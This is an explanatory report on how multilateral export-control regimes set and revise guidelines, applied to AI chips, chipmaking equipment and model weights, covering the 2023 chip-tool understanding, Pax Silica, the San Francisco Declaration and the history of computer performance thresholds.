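# How voluntary export-control guidelines for advanced AI chips and models are set and revised

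## What voluntary export-control guidelines are

Voluntary export-control guidelines are rules that governments of exporting countries agree on for approving, attaching conditions to, or refusing sales of sensitive goods, software and technology. The agreement is a political promise that each government carries out under its own law, and its own officials decide on each sale. Countries that supply nuclear equipment began to work this way in the 1970s, and countries that supply chemicals, missiles, conventional weapons and advanced electronics adopted the method later. In the 2020s, several governments have applied parts of it to AI chips and the machines that make them.

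### The basic terms

A dual-use item is a product, software or technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. An industrial laser, for example, may weld ship hulls or go into a weapon. States use export controls to regulate trade in such items and in military goods. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes export controls from sanctions, which target a particular state or buyer to change its behaviour. Export controls traditionally apply to every destination and are meant to stop the spread of weapons. This distinction has become less clear in recent years, as the United States and China have both used export controls as leverage in trade disputes.

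Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains that European Union export controls cover physical goods as well as intangible transfers such as know-how, design files and some kinds of remote technical help. An engineer who emails controlled drawings to a customer abroad may therefore need the same permission as a company that ships the finished machine.

That permission is called a licence, and the exporter must apply for it before exporting. Officials may consider the destination country, the security situation around it, the sensitivity of the item, the buyer's credentials and the stated use, according to the Secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers the widest range of goods of the regimes described below. Some sales don't need a separate application. For example, the EU gives exporters a standing authorisation to send many listed items to nine trusted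 destinations, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

A control list tells exporters which items need a licence. Most entries depend on a technical measurement. Since November 2026, for example, the EU list has covered rechargeable battery cells only if they store more than 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). As batteries improved, the old limit had apparently begun to cover ordinary cells as well as unusual ones.

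The list identifies the items, and the guidelines proper, a companion text, set out when governments should refuse a request to export them and what to require of the buyer or the buyer's government before approving it. Regimes call these requirements conditions of supply. Because no list is complete, the guidelines may also call for a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows of a dangerous end use or the government warns of one. Missile suppliers made this a common requirement in 2003, and nuclear suppliers did so in 2004.

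### Politically binding and legally binding

Unlike a treaty, a politically binding text creates no rights or duties under international law, so a government that disregards it faces diplomatic trouble rather than a legal claim. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, is now trying to describe such texts more precisely. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented its drafting committee's provisional definition: a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. To distinguish these agreements from treaties, the committee calls the states involved "participants" rather than "parties" and says that they "adopt" an agreement rather than "conclude" it.

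Regimes have long chosen their words with the same care. The Nuclear Suppliers Group calls its participants "participating governments" rather than "members" because no treaty created it, though most outside writers still say "members". The guidelines that the Australia Group adopted in 2002 for chemical and biological exports leave a blank for each participant's name. The text, as reproduced by the Acronym Institute, opens "The Government of xxx has, after careful consideration", and goes on to declare how that government will act when it considers a transfer. On paper, each government is therefore announcing its own national policy, which matches those of the other participants.

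The rules still have legal force. Fife notes that a non-binding agreement can have binding effects inside a participant's own legal system, and export-control agreements are meant to have such effects. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) implements the lists of all four regimes in a regulation that is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A company that exports a listed item without a licence breaks the law, even though the governments that chose the item made only a non-binding commitment to one another.

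Some binding law also underlies the guidelines. SIPRI points out that the Geneva Conventions, Security Council Resolution 1540 and other commitments require states to regulate this trade, but that states largely decide the content of the controls. Regime guidelines supply much of that content. However, Resolution 1540 concerns weapons of mass destruction, so it provides little legal basis for controls on computer chips.

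### The four regimes and their predecessor

Four informal groups of supplier governments, called supplier regimes, maintain the main guidelines and lists. All four work by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participant objects.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 participating governments, including the United States, Russia and China. It grew out of meetings that major suppliers held in London after India's 1974 nuclear test. The test had shown that a buyer could use peaceful nuclear technology to make an explosive. The group's first guidelines, published in 1978, cover items made especially for nuclear work. A second set, from 1992, covers dual-use items that could help a weapons programme. The group has no formal secretariat and does not vote on licences.

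The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 partners. It mainly covers rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. The MTCR guidelines set a strong presumption of denial for exports of these systems and their major subsystems, whatever the purpose of the sale. The only exports they forbid outright are factories for making such systems. Governments have more discretion over a second category of less sensitive parts and smaller missiles.

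The Australia Group, which suppliers formed in 1985, covers chemical and biological weapons. Its participants are 42 countries and the European Union, and it lists chemicals, biological agents and the equipment for handling or making them. For example, it recently lowered the limit for automated DNA and RNA synthesizers from 1,500 bases to 500, so machines that can build continuous chains of more than 500 bases now need a licence. Participants harmonise their lists but "determine proliferation risks for themselves", as the Australia Group (2026) said after its June plenary.

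The Wassenaar Arrangement, in operation since 1996, covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. It has 42 participating states, including Russia but not China. Its dual-use list contains more than 1,000 items and has separate categories for electronics and computers, so AI chips and the tools for making them fit most naturally under this regime. A plenary of all participants normally meets once a year in Vienna, usually in December, and an Experts Group prepares changes to the lists.

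Wassenaar replaced the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and 16 allies restricted sales to communist states from 1950 until March 1994. Like Wassenaar, COCOM had no treaty. After the Cold War, its members judged that an East–West embargo no longer made sense and designed a successor that is formally directed against no state and included Russia as a founder. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page states that the plenary takes all its decisions by consensus, and SIPRI reports that Russia has been blocking new list entries in Wassenaar and in the two other regimes to which it belongs. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, therefore cannot be right about current practice when it says that governments lost the veto over list changes that they had held in COCOM. Governments do have freedom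 in how they apply the list.

### From an agreed text to a single shipment

Wassenaar's dual-use list covers lithography technology, for example, which is used to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines. The Experts Group in Vienna works out the wording of such an entry and the plenary adopts it, but companies don't have to do anything at this stage.

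The entry then has to become law. In the EU, the Commission copies regime decisions into the common list, and the European Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, which either can extend by another two. This takes most of a year. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024 entered the EU list in November 2025. Relaxations take just as long. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the member governments removed underwater vision and lighting systems, which they no longer thought militarily significant. The EU entries stayed in force until 20 November 2026. Outside the EU, Norway follows the EU text, while the UK government (2025) prints a code letter under each entry that comes from a regime, such as W for Wassenaar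 and M for the missile regime.

The last step is the licence, which a national authority decides on alone. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell its most advanced machine, which uses extreme ultraviolet light and cost about $150 million, to a customer in China. American officials wanted to stop the sale but could not block it directly, because United States parts made up less than 25% of the machine's value, the threshold for requiring an American licence. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, they held at least four rounds of talks to persuade the Dutch government, and in July 2019 they gave the prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence report on what China might gain. The licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

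The licence's expiry is recorded in a public Dutch database, but the account of the lobbying rests on unnamed sources, and the timing suggests American influence without proving it. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that the government had "sovereign discretion" over such licences, which was an accurate statement of the rules. Wassenaar required the Netherlands to control exports of the machine but left the Dutch to decide whether to approve the sale, even if another participant had refused a similar order. The government can also revoke a licence after granting it. The Next Web (2024) reported that the Dutch government had partly revoked ASML's licence to ship two less advanced models to China.

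Governments therefore have discretion at several points. They can withhold consent in Vienna, choose how quickly to change their own lists, and approve or refuse individual buyers. The missile guidelines limit discretion over individual buyers through a presumption of denial, but there is no comparable limit for most dual-use electronics.

### What there is to control in AI

Controls on AI could attach to four different things, and the regimes' methods suit some of them much better than others.

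AI chips are the easiest items to fit into a control list because they are physical products with a measurable peak speed. A list entry can set a performance threshold, as the EU's has done since 2025. But buyers need chips in large numbers, and a government that licenses a shipment has to worry about where each chip ends up.

Chipmaking equipment is one stage earlier in the supply chain. It includes lithography machines and tools for depositing thin layers of material, inspecting the masks that carry circuit patterns, and cleaning wafers. Refusing to export a machine limits what the buyer's country can later manufacture for itself, whereas refusing a chip denies the buyer computing power immediately. The machines are few and expensive (the ASML case concerned a single licence for one machine), and one firm holds most of the lithography market, so few governments need to agree.

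Model weights are the numerical parameters that a developer obtains by training an AI model. Anyone who has them, along with the model's code and enough computing power, can run the model. Because weights are stored as a file, an exporter can send a copy without a customs inspection and keep the original, but cannot take the copy back. Control lists have always covered some software and technology as well as goods, but there is no obvious measure for identifying dangerous weights, as there is with range and payload for missiles.

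Remote access is the hardest case to fit within the idea of an export. A company can rent chips in a data centre abroad, or send questions to a model that runs there, without receiving the hardware or the model's weights. A licence to ship chips to the data centre's owner does not by itself specify who will use them. On 15 November 2026, the United States addressed one form of remote access with a new rule. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) reports that the rule aims to keep companies headquartered in China and other countries of concern from using advanced American AI chips in third countries' data centres.

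### Where AI stands in December 2026

No supplier regime exists for AI. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, Wassenaar governments tightened or adjusted their control on high-performance computers as recently as 2022, but Russia has since blocked several proposed additions to the list, and a growing number of states and the EU have put the blocked items on their own lists instead. The Australia Group discussed AI at its 2026 plenary and recorded only that AI carries benefits and risks. In November 2026, ten governments, led by the United States, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which promises joint protection of AI supply chains. The text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) contains no control list and no criteria for granting a licence. The United States also has its own chip rules, some of which apply to sales by companies in other countries.

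## Choosing the participants and the form of commitment

Governments that want common export guidelines first have to decide whom to invite. A few suppliers with similar interests can often agree on strict terms, but a buyer they refuse may find another seller outside the group. A wider group leaves fewer outside sellers, but its talks are slower and its terms usually weaker. Under the consensus rule, each additional member can also block later changes, as Russia has done in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The founders then have to choose the form of their commitment. They can tie it to a treaty, exchange letters, sign a public declaration or leave it unwritten, and suppliers have tried all four.

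### Three foundings

The Zangger Committee, the oldest of the nuclear suppliers' groups, began as an attempt to interpret a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), when parties export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons. The same rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing or using the material. But the treaty does not list this equipment, and a supplier that read the phrase broadly risked losing orders to one that read it narrowly. In 1971, 15 supplier governments started meeting in Vienna under a Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger, to agree on one interpretation. They drew up a "trigger list", so named because exporting an item on it triggers the need for safeguards. In August 1974, several of them sent the IAEA matching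 letters promising to follow it.

The committee's work rested on a legal duty in the treaty, but the treaty also limited what the committee could do. Governments outside the treaty had no such duty, including France, a major nuclear exporter that did not join until 1992. The committee also had little basis for dealing with matters the treaty left out, such as protecting nuclear material against theft. India, another non-party, had carried out its May 1974 nuclear test with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

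The London meetings that followed were not held under a treaty. Seven governments took part from April 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France could attend because this did not commit it to anything under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By January 1976, the seven had exchanged letters promising to apply the same guidelines. These went further than the treaty by calling for buyers to physically protect nuclear material and for suppliers to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce material for bombs. The seven could not agree to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear sites, and that condition was only added in a later revision. Eight more governments, some from Eastern Europe, had joined by the time the group published its guidelines in 1978. Many developing countries resented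 the secrecy of the talks. They had accepted a treaty that promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a closed group of exporters was now adding conditions.

The G7 countries had no treaty to interpret when they negotiated the Missile Technology Control Regime in the 1980s. Although they were close allies, they needed about four years of talks before they announced it in April 1987. The Soviet Union and China, both missile exporters, stayed outside. In 1988 it emerged that China, which the founders could not hold to their strict rules, had sold Saudi Arabia DF-3 missiles. These can fly more than 2,000 kilometres, several times the regime's 300-kilometre threshold.

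A small group of friendly countries therefore does not always reach agreement quickly. The London suppliers included Cold War adversaries and still finished their first text in under a year. Their subject probably helped, because they were discussing sales to third countries, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more states to have nuclear weapons.

### Adherence without a vote

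A government outside a regime can still apply its guidelines, a practice known as adherence. The government declares that it will follow the guidelines and the control list, changes its law to match, and usually notifies the regime. It has no part in the regime's decisions, so the regime gains a cooperating supplier without adding a possible veto. The adherent may gain easier access to technology or a better case for joining later. India announced in 2008 that it would follow both the missile and the nuclear guidelines. It joined the missile regime in 2016 but remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China and some other participants have opposed its admission.

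Adherents interpret the text for themselves, which can lead to disputes. China promised in 1992 to observe the missile guidelines. The United States soon accused it of breaking the promise by helping Pakistan with the M-11, a missile close to the regime's range and payload limits, and imposed sanctions in 1993. China denied any breach. It applied for full membership in 2004, but the partners have never accepted its application.

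Adherence without membership matters for AI chips mainly because of Taiwan, which makes most of them. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it cannot join the supplier regimes, but it bases its own control list on theirs.

### Who supplies AI

One or a few firms dominate most of the steps an AI chip goes through before it reaches a data centre. The figures for fabrication and memory below are estimates by the market-research firms TrendForce and Counterpoint, and the chip-design figure reflects common industry estimates.

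| Step | Largest suppliers | Approximate share | Home governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia | More than 80% of sales (2025) | United States |
| Contract fabrication | TSMC | 70% of world revenue (mid-2025) | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix about 60%, the three together nearly all (mid-2025) | South Korea, United States |
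| Advanced models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba | No standard measure | United States, China |
| Refining of strategic minerals | Chinese refiners | About 70% on average | China |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. An agreement among the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would cover most of the world's supply for the four hardware steps at the top of the table. Japan belongs in the group too, because its firms make other chipmaking machines and many of the materials. This group is smaller than the London suppliers' group of 1975, and the other four governments are allies or partners of the United States.

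For models, however, a group without China could restrict only part of the supply, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download.

China is also strong at the start of the hardware supply chain. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals. These include gallium, graphite and rare earths, which chipmakers and their suppliers need. The Chinese government has also begun to control its own AI exports. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The technologies cover areas such as large models, AI agents,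 chip design and computing clusters. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters have to register sales of these technologies with the commerce ministry.

China is thus both the main target of the existing chip controls and a supplier that others depend on. The Soviet Union was also a rival in 1975, but the London guidelines were aimed at third countries. A consensus group that included China could hardly agree to deny China chips, but it might agree to keep certain technologies from others. For example, the Chinese proposal would prohibit exports of some AI systems that generate malicious code, which Western governments presumably don't want to spread either. A group that excludes China can adopt the chip controls its members want, but China can respond by withholding minerals, and it has a strong reason to build substitutes for whatever the group refuses to sell.

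### The 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment

The closest equivalent in AI to a small suppliers' group is an unwritten understanding among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China without waiting for its allies. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research then stood to lose Chinese orders that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still accept. Officials from the three governments reached the understanding in Washington at the end of January 2023. They published no text and at first would barely confirm that a deal existed.

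The terms of their agreement can only be inferred from what they did next. Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands followed on 1 September with a licensing rule for the more advanced of ASML's immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. Neither rule named China, and each government could present its measure as national policy. Because they acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia had no chance to object. About seven months passed between the understanding and the last of the new rules, less time than the EU normally needs to copy an agreed regime list into its own law.

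An unwritten deal leaves much unsettled, however, and the partners have since argued about how far their cooperation should go. Phoenix TV's *荷兰正式加入美方主导的所谓“硅和平”机制* (2026) reported in June that the Dutch and American governments agreed on withholding ASML's equipment for making advanced AI chips, but not on the sale and maintenance of machines for older production processes. A bill in the United States Congress, the MATCH Act, would create a way to force allies to cooperate. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington that month to object, saying that cooperation had to be voluntary and equal. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that by December Congress was adding the bill to its annual defence legislation, despite strong Dutch and French opposition.

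*Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026) argues that the United States must rally its partners to keep militarily important equipment from China. Few in the three governments would dispute the need for partners, but they disagree over which equipment counts as militarily important. An agreed list would at least have recorded the answer in 2023.

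### Pax Silica

On the same visit, Sjoerdsma signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Pax Silica sought broad membership. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement about wider access to AI. The Standard reported 26 signatories in November. Phoenix TV notes that Taiwan endorses the initiative without being a signatory, a position that resembles adherence.

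The initiative covers minerals, energy, manufacturing and investment as well as security, and the United States has offered money to support it. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. In August it invited bids to build a cargo-verification system, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million available. The system would use cryptographic checks on shipments and AI-assisted risk scores to help customs officers choose what to inspect. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or whether anyone had won the Panama award. If the money arrives, it would give governments that sell little AI technology a reason to join that a pure suppliers' group does not offer.

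### What the San Francisco Declaration commits its signatories to

Ten Pax Silica participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Five are in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) and three in the Middle East (Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates). The other two are the United Kingdom and the United States. The text calls them "participants", the usual word in a politically binding agreement. It also uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's official term for AI since September. A footnote notes that some participants call it artificial intelligence.

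Most of the Declaration is preamble. Its operative part, which Tulsa Today reproduces, declares a "common understanding" that protecting critical infrastructure (such as ports, energy systems and communications networks) and sensitive technologies is essential to economic security. The definition of sensitive technologies has two parts.

The first part defines the technologies as goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and inputs, and the means of producing them, as long as they are "essential to SI supply chains". Chips and lithography machines clearly qualify. Model weights probably qualify as software or knowledge, though the text does not mention them.

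The second part concerns harm. A technology counts as sensitive if "hostile actors" who acquired it, whether by theft, illicit transfer or other means, would gain a "meaningful" military or intelligence advantage or "undue economic leverage" over the participants. It also counts if its unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant risks to the participants' economic and national security. The inclusion of economic leverage makes this broader than the older regimes, which formally deal with weapons and military capability.

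This test depends on a transfer's consequences, and officials could not use it to decide on a licence. Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell an etching machine to a Chinese chipmaker. The Declaration does not define who counts as a hostile actor, how much advantage is meaningful, or how advanced a machine has to be. If Japan licenses the sale, the transfer is neither illicit nor unauthorised. The United States could still call it an acquisition by a hostile actor, and both governments could claim to be acting within the text.

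A supplier regime would settle such questions with a control list and numerical thresholds. The Declaration has neither, whereas the EU published an updated list with exact performance limits for data-centre chips four days after the signing. The signatories also do not promise to require licences, refuse particular sales, or send denial notifications, which regime members use to tell one another that they have turned a buyer down. Without those notifications, a second supplier may unknowingly fill an order that the first has refused. On enforcement, the preamble reaffirms the importance of cooperating on "our respective policies", which leaves each government to follow its own policy.

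The one practical step in the text is a resolve to set up working groups. The Declaration does not specify them. The State Department's introduction to it proposes five:

- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply-chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

None of these groups has export licensing in its title, though the third or fifth could take it up. Delegates discussed what the groups might deliver within six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report from WAM, the Emirati state news agency. So the first results could come around May 2027.

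The Declaration doesn't commit the ten governments to a joint list of AI technologies and supply chains that need more protection, although Sky TG24's *IA, Usa e alleati firmano un accordo anti Cina* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that they had agreed to create one. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, did say that it would help countries reach a consensus on which technologies are sensitive, and he may have such a list in mind.

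### Who has signed and who has not

Helberg also told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week, as Anews and other outlets reported. By early December there was no public confirmation that any of them had signed. The Standard, writing after the Shenzhen summit of 19 November, still counted ten signatories. The Netherlands signed the other Pax Silica text, the founding declaration, in June 2026, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed it for the EU the same month, but neither signature covers the San Francisco text.

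The missing Dutch signature matters more than the other three. The ten signatories include Japan, South Korea and the United States, which are home to the leading chip designers and memory makers and several large toolmakers, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based. A joint list without those two governments would leave out the most concentrated steps in the supply chain, unless they chose to follow it on their own.

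Several of the ten are more important as buyers or transit points than as suppliers. The UAE is the site of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus (The National, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026), which would need enormous numbers of imported chips. A suppliers' group would normally impose conditions on supplying such a country. Including the UAE in the group may make it more willing to protect what it buys, but could also make strict conditions harder to agree on.

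The United States did not relax its own rules in return for a signature. In the same week, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also affects sales to the UAE and chip designers based in Israel.

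### China's objection and the signatories' case

China objected the day after the signing. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "forming exclusive groupings", Tseng reported. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that AI depends on shared code, an international division of labour and varied markets, so shutting China out will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the signatories' own companies of customers. The commentary gives no figures, but losing customers is a real concern for ASML, and the Dutch government is making much the same case in Washington. Developing countries made a similar complaint about exclusivity against the London suppliers. China has since joined the group that grew out of the London meetings and now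 applies its guidelines to others.

The signatories' case for cooperation starts with a supply chain that crosses borders. Helberg gave the example that the knowledge to design a chip, the machine to make it and the port that ships it may each be in a different country, so no government can protect the whole chain alone. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, argued similarly in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* that a country gains more control over its technology through alliances than by working in isolation, an approach he called "Collaborative Sovereignty". Both arguments support some kind of cooperation, but neither establishes how many countries it should include or whether China should be one of them.

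The State Department also said when Pax Silica began that it was not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That position became harder to maintain in August 2026, when Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) reported on a draft American letter. The letter warned countries that had signed up to Pax Silica or the statement on access to AI that they could not also join China's rival framework, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. China had launched the organization in Shanghai in July with 29 founding members, and it soon had 37.

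Some partners still maintain ties with both camps. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, according to The Standard. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of practical cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. A loose declaration allows this, but these governments would find it much harder to sign a common list of technologies to withhold from China.

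## Setting technical limits for AI chips

A group of suppliers that wants to control advanced AI chips has to define "advanced", much as the nuclear suppliers had to agree on what "especially designed or prepared" meant. For computers and chips, regimes usually set a performance threshold, and products that reach it need a licence.

### What makes a limit usable

An exporter should be able to test a product against the limit using the manufacturer's data sheet. The first American limit on AI chips, in October 2022, made this difficult. It was set in trillions of operations per second, and companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) accepts this criticism and introduces a new measure.

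A limit should also be hard to design around. Chip designers read the rules before they plan their next product. If a rule measures a feature that buyers can do without, designers will cut that feature and keep the rest.

The limit also has to avoid covering ordinary goods, which is difficult when computers improve quickly. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that in 1992 the US Commerce Department required a licence for computers rated above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The 1992 limit would therefore have covered the computers in most offices.

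### Wassenaar's computer limits

MTOPS was the unit of composite theoretical performance (CTP), the rating that COCOM and then the Wassenaar Arrangement used for computers. CTP was an estimate of how many operations a machine could theoretically perform per second, with operations on shorter numbers counted for less. A 16-bit operation, for example, counted half as much as a 64-bit one.

Governments raised the limit as processors improved. In January 2002 the United States announced that it would raise its licensing threshold for countries such as China and Russia from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the reported reason was Intel's new Itanium chip, which put a popular 32-processor server at about that level. In December, Wassenaar raised its common limit from 28,000 to the same 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance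 Computer Update* (2003).

A 1995 Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments judged MTOPS a poor benchmark, and an American government review agreed in 2004. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons. Cheap processors had gained special instructions for handling short numbers in video and sound. CTP counted these operations, which overstated a machine's capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also failed to distinguish clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once and were more valuable for weapons research.

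Wassenaar therefore adopted a new measure in December 2005, adjusted peak performance (APP). It counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = the sum, over all processors, of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second, in trillions)

The weight applied to a processor's peak speed is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other kind. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), and the first limit was 0.75 WT. An ordinary cluster could therefore reach a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second before it needed a licence (2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75), while a vector machine needed one at about 0.83 trillion.

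American officials also considered measuring memory speed or the speed of the connections between processors. They rejected both because the terms were hard to define or the calculation required even more confidential data from manufacturers. They set the limit at 0.75 WT partly because Chinese institutions had already built powerful clusters from ordinary parts, and a lower limit would have restricted machines that China could assemble for itself.

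The formula has lasted, but the limit has moved repeatedly:

| Wassenaar plenary | Measure | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | CTP | 28,000 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS |
| December 2005 | APP replaces CTP | 190,000 MTOPS | 0.75 WT |
| December 2009, 2011 and 2013 | APP | 0.75 WT | 8.0 WT, after three increases |
| December 2015 | APP | 8.0 WT | 12.5 WT |
| Between 2016 and 2020 | APP | 12.5 WT | 29 WT |
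| December 2021 | APP | 29 WT | 70 WT |

The 2015 figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The limit rose about 93-fold over the 16 years from 2005, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

The most recent increase raised the limit from 29 to 70 WT. Some participating states manufactured large servers with 32 processor sockets, which were approaching the old limit and would probably exceed it with the processors due in 2022. Banks, hospitals and other businesses also wanted more database servers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), the governments chose 70 WT to leave room for a few years' growth before they would need to adjust the limit again. The United States expected no change in the number of licence applications,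 because the increase only kept pace with the machines. It still took 15 months to apply the new limit, partly because American law requires a report to Congress 60 days before such a change.

APP is a poor measure for AI, however, because it leaves out operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Officials had good reason to exclude these in 2005, but they make up most of the work of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, can perform 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second but only one trillion 64-bit operations, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. Even with the higher weight of 0.9, eight H20s would add about 7 WT to a server's score, a tenth of the Wassenaar limit.

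### The interconnect test

The United States set its own limits for AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of these limits: its operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by their bit length reached 4,800 or more, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The second condition made sense because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and slow connections leave the chips idle. Graphics cards for gaming usually lack such fast connections, so the condition also spared most consumer products. Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, scored 4,992 under the first condition and had a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

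Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. It changed the newer H100 in much the same way and sold it as the H800. Buyers lost some efficiency when they connected many chips, but could partly make up for it in software. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

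The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded within a year that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones. In October 2023 it published new limits without the interconnect test, and they took effect in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* reports that the A800 and H800 then needed licences too, because their connection speed no longer mattered. The bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter, but the published limits contain no such test, and National Law Review lists the parameter's removal among the changes.

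### Total processing performance and performance density

The 2023 limits use two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) refines the arithmetic test of 2022:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip handles several number formats, its TPP is the highest value any of them gives. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from changing the TPP just by quoting a different format. For example, a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit as 16-bit operations per second has the same TPP in both formats.

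The second measure relates this speed to the amount of silicon:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area, in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and one product may contain several. Non-planar transistors are the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips. The applicable area includes only logic dies with these transistors, so a designer can't lower the density by attaching a large, cheap die made with an older process.

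The American rule combines the two measures in an upper and a lower tier:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

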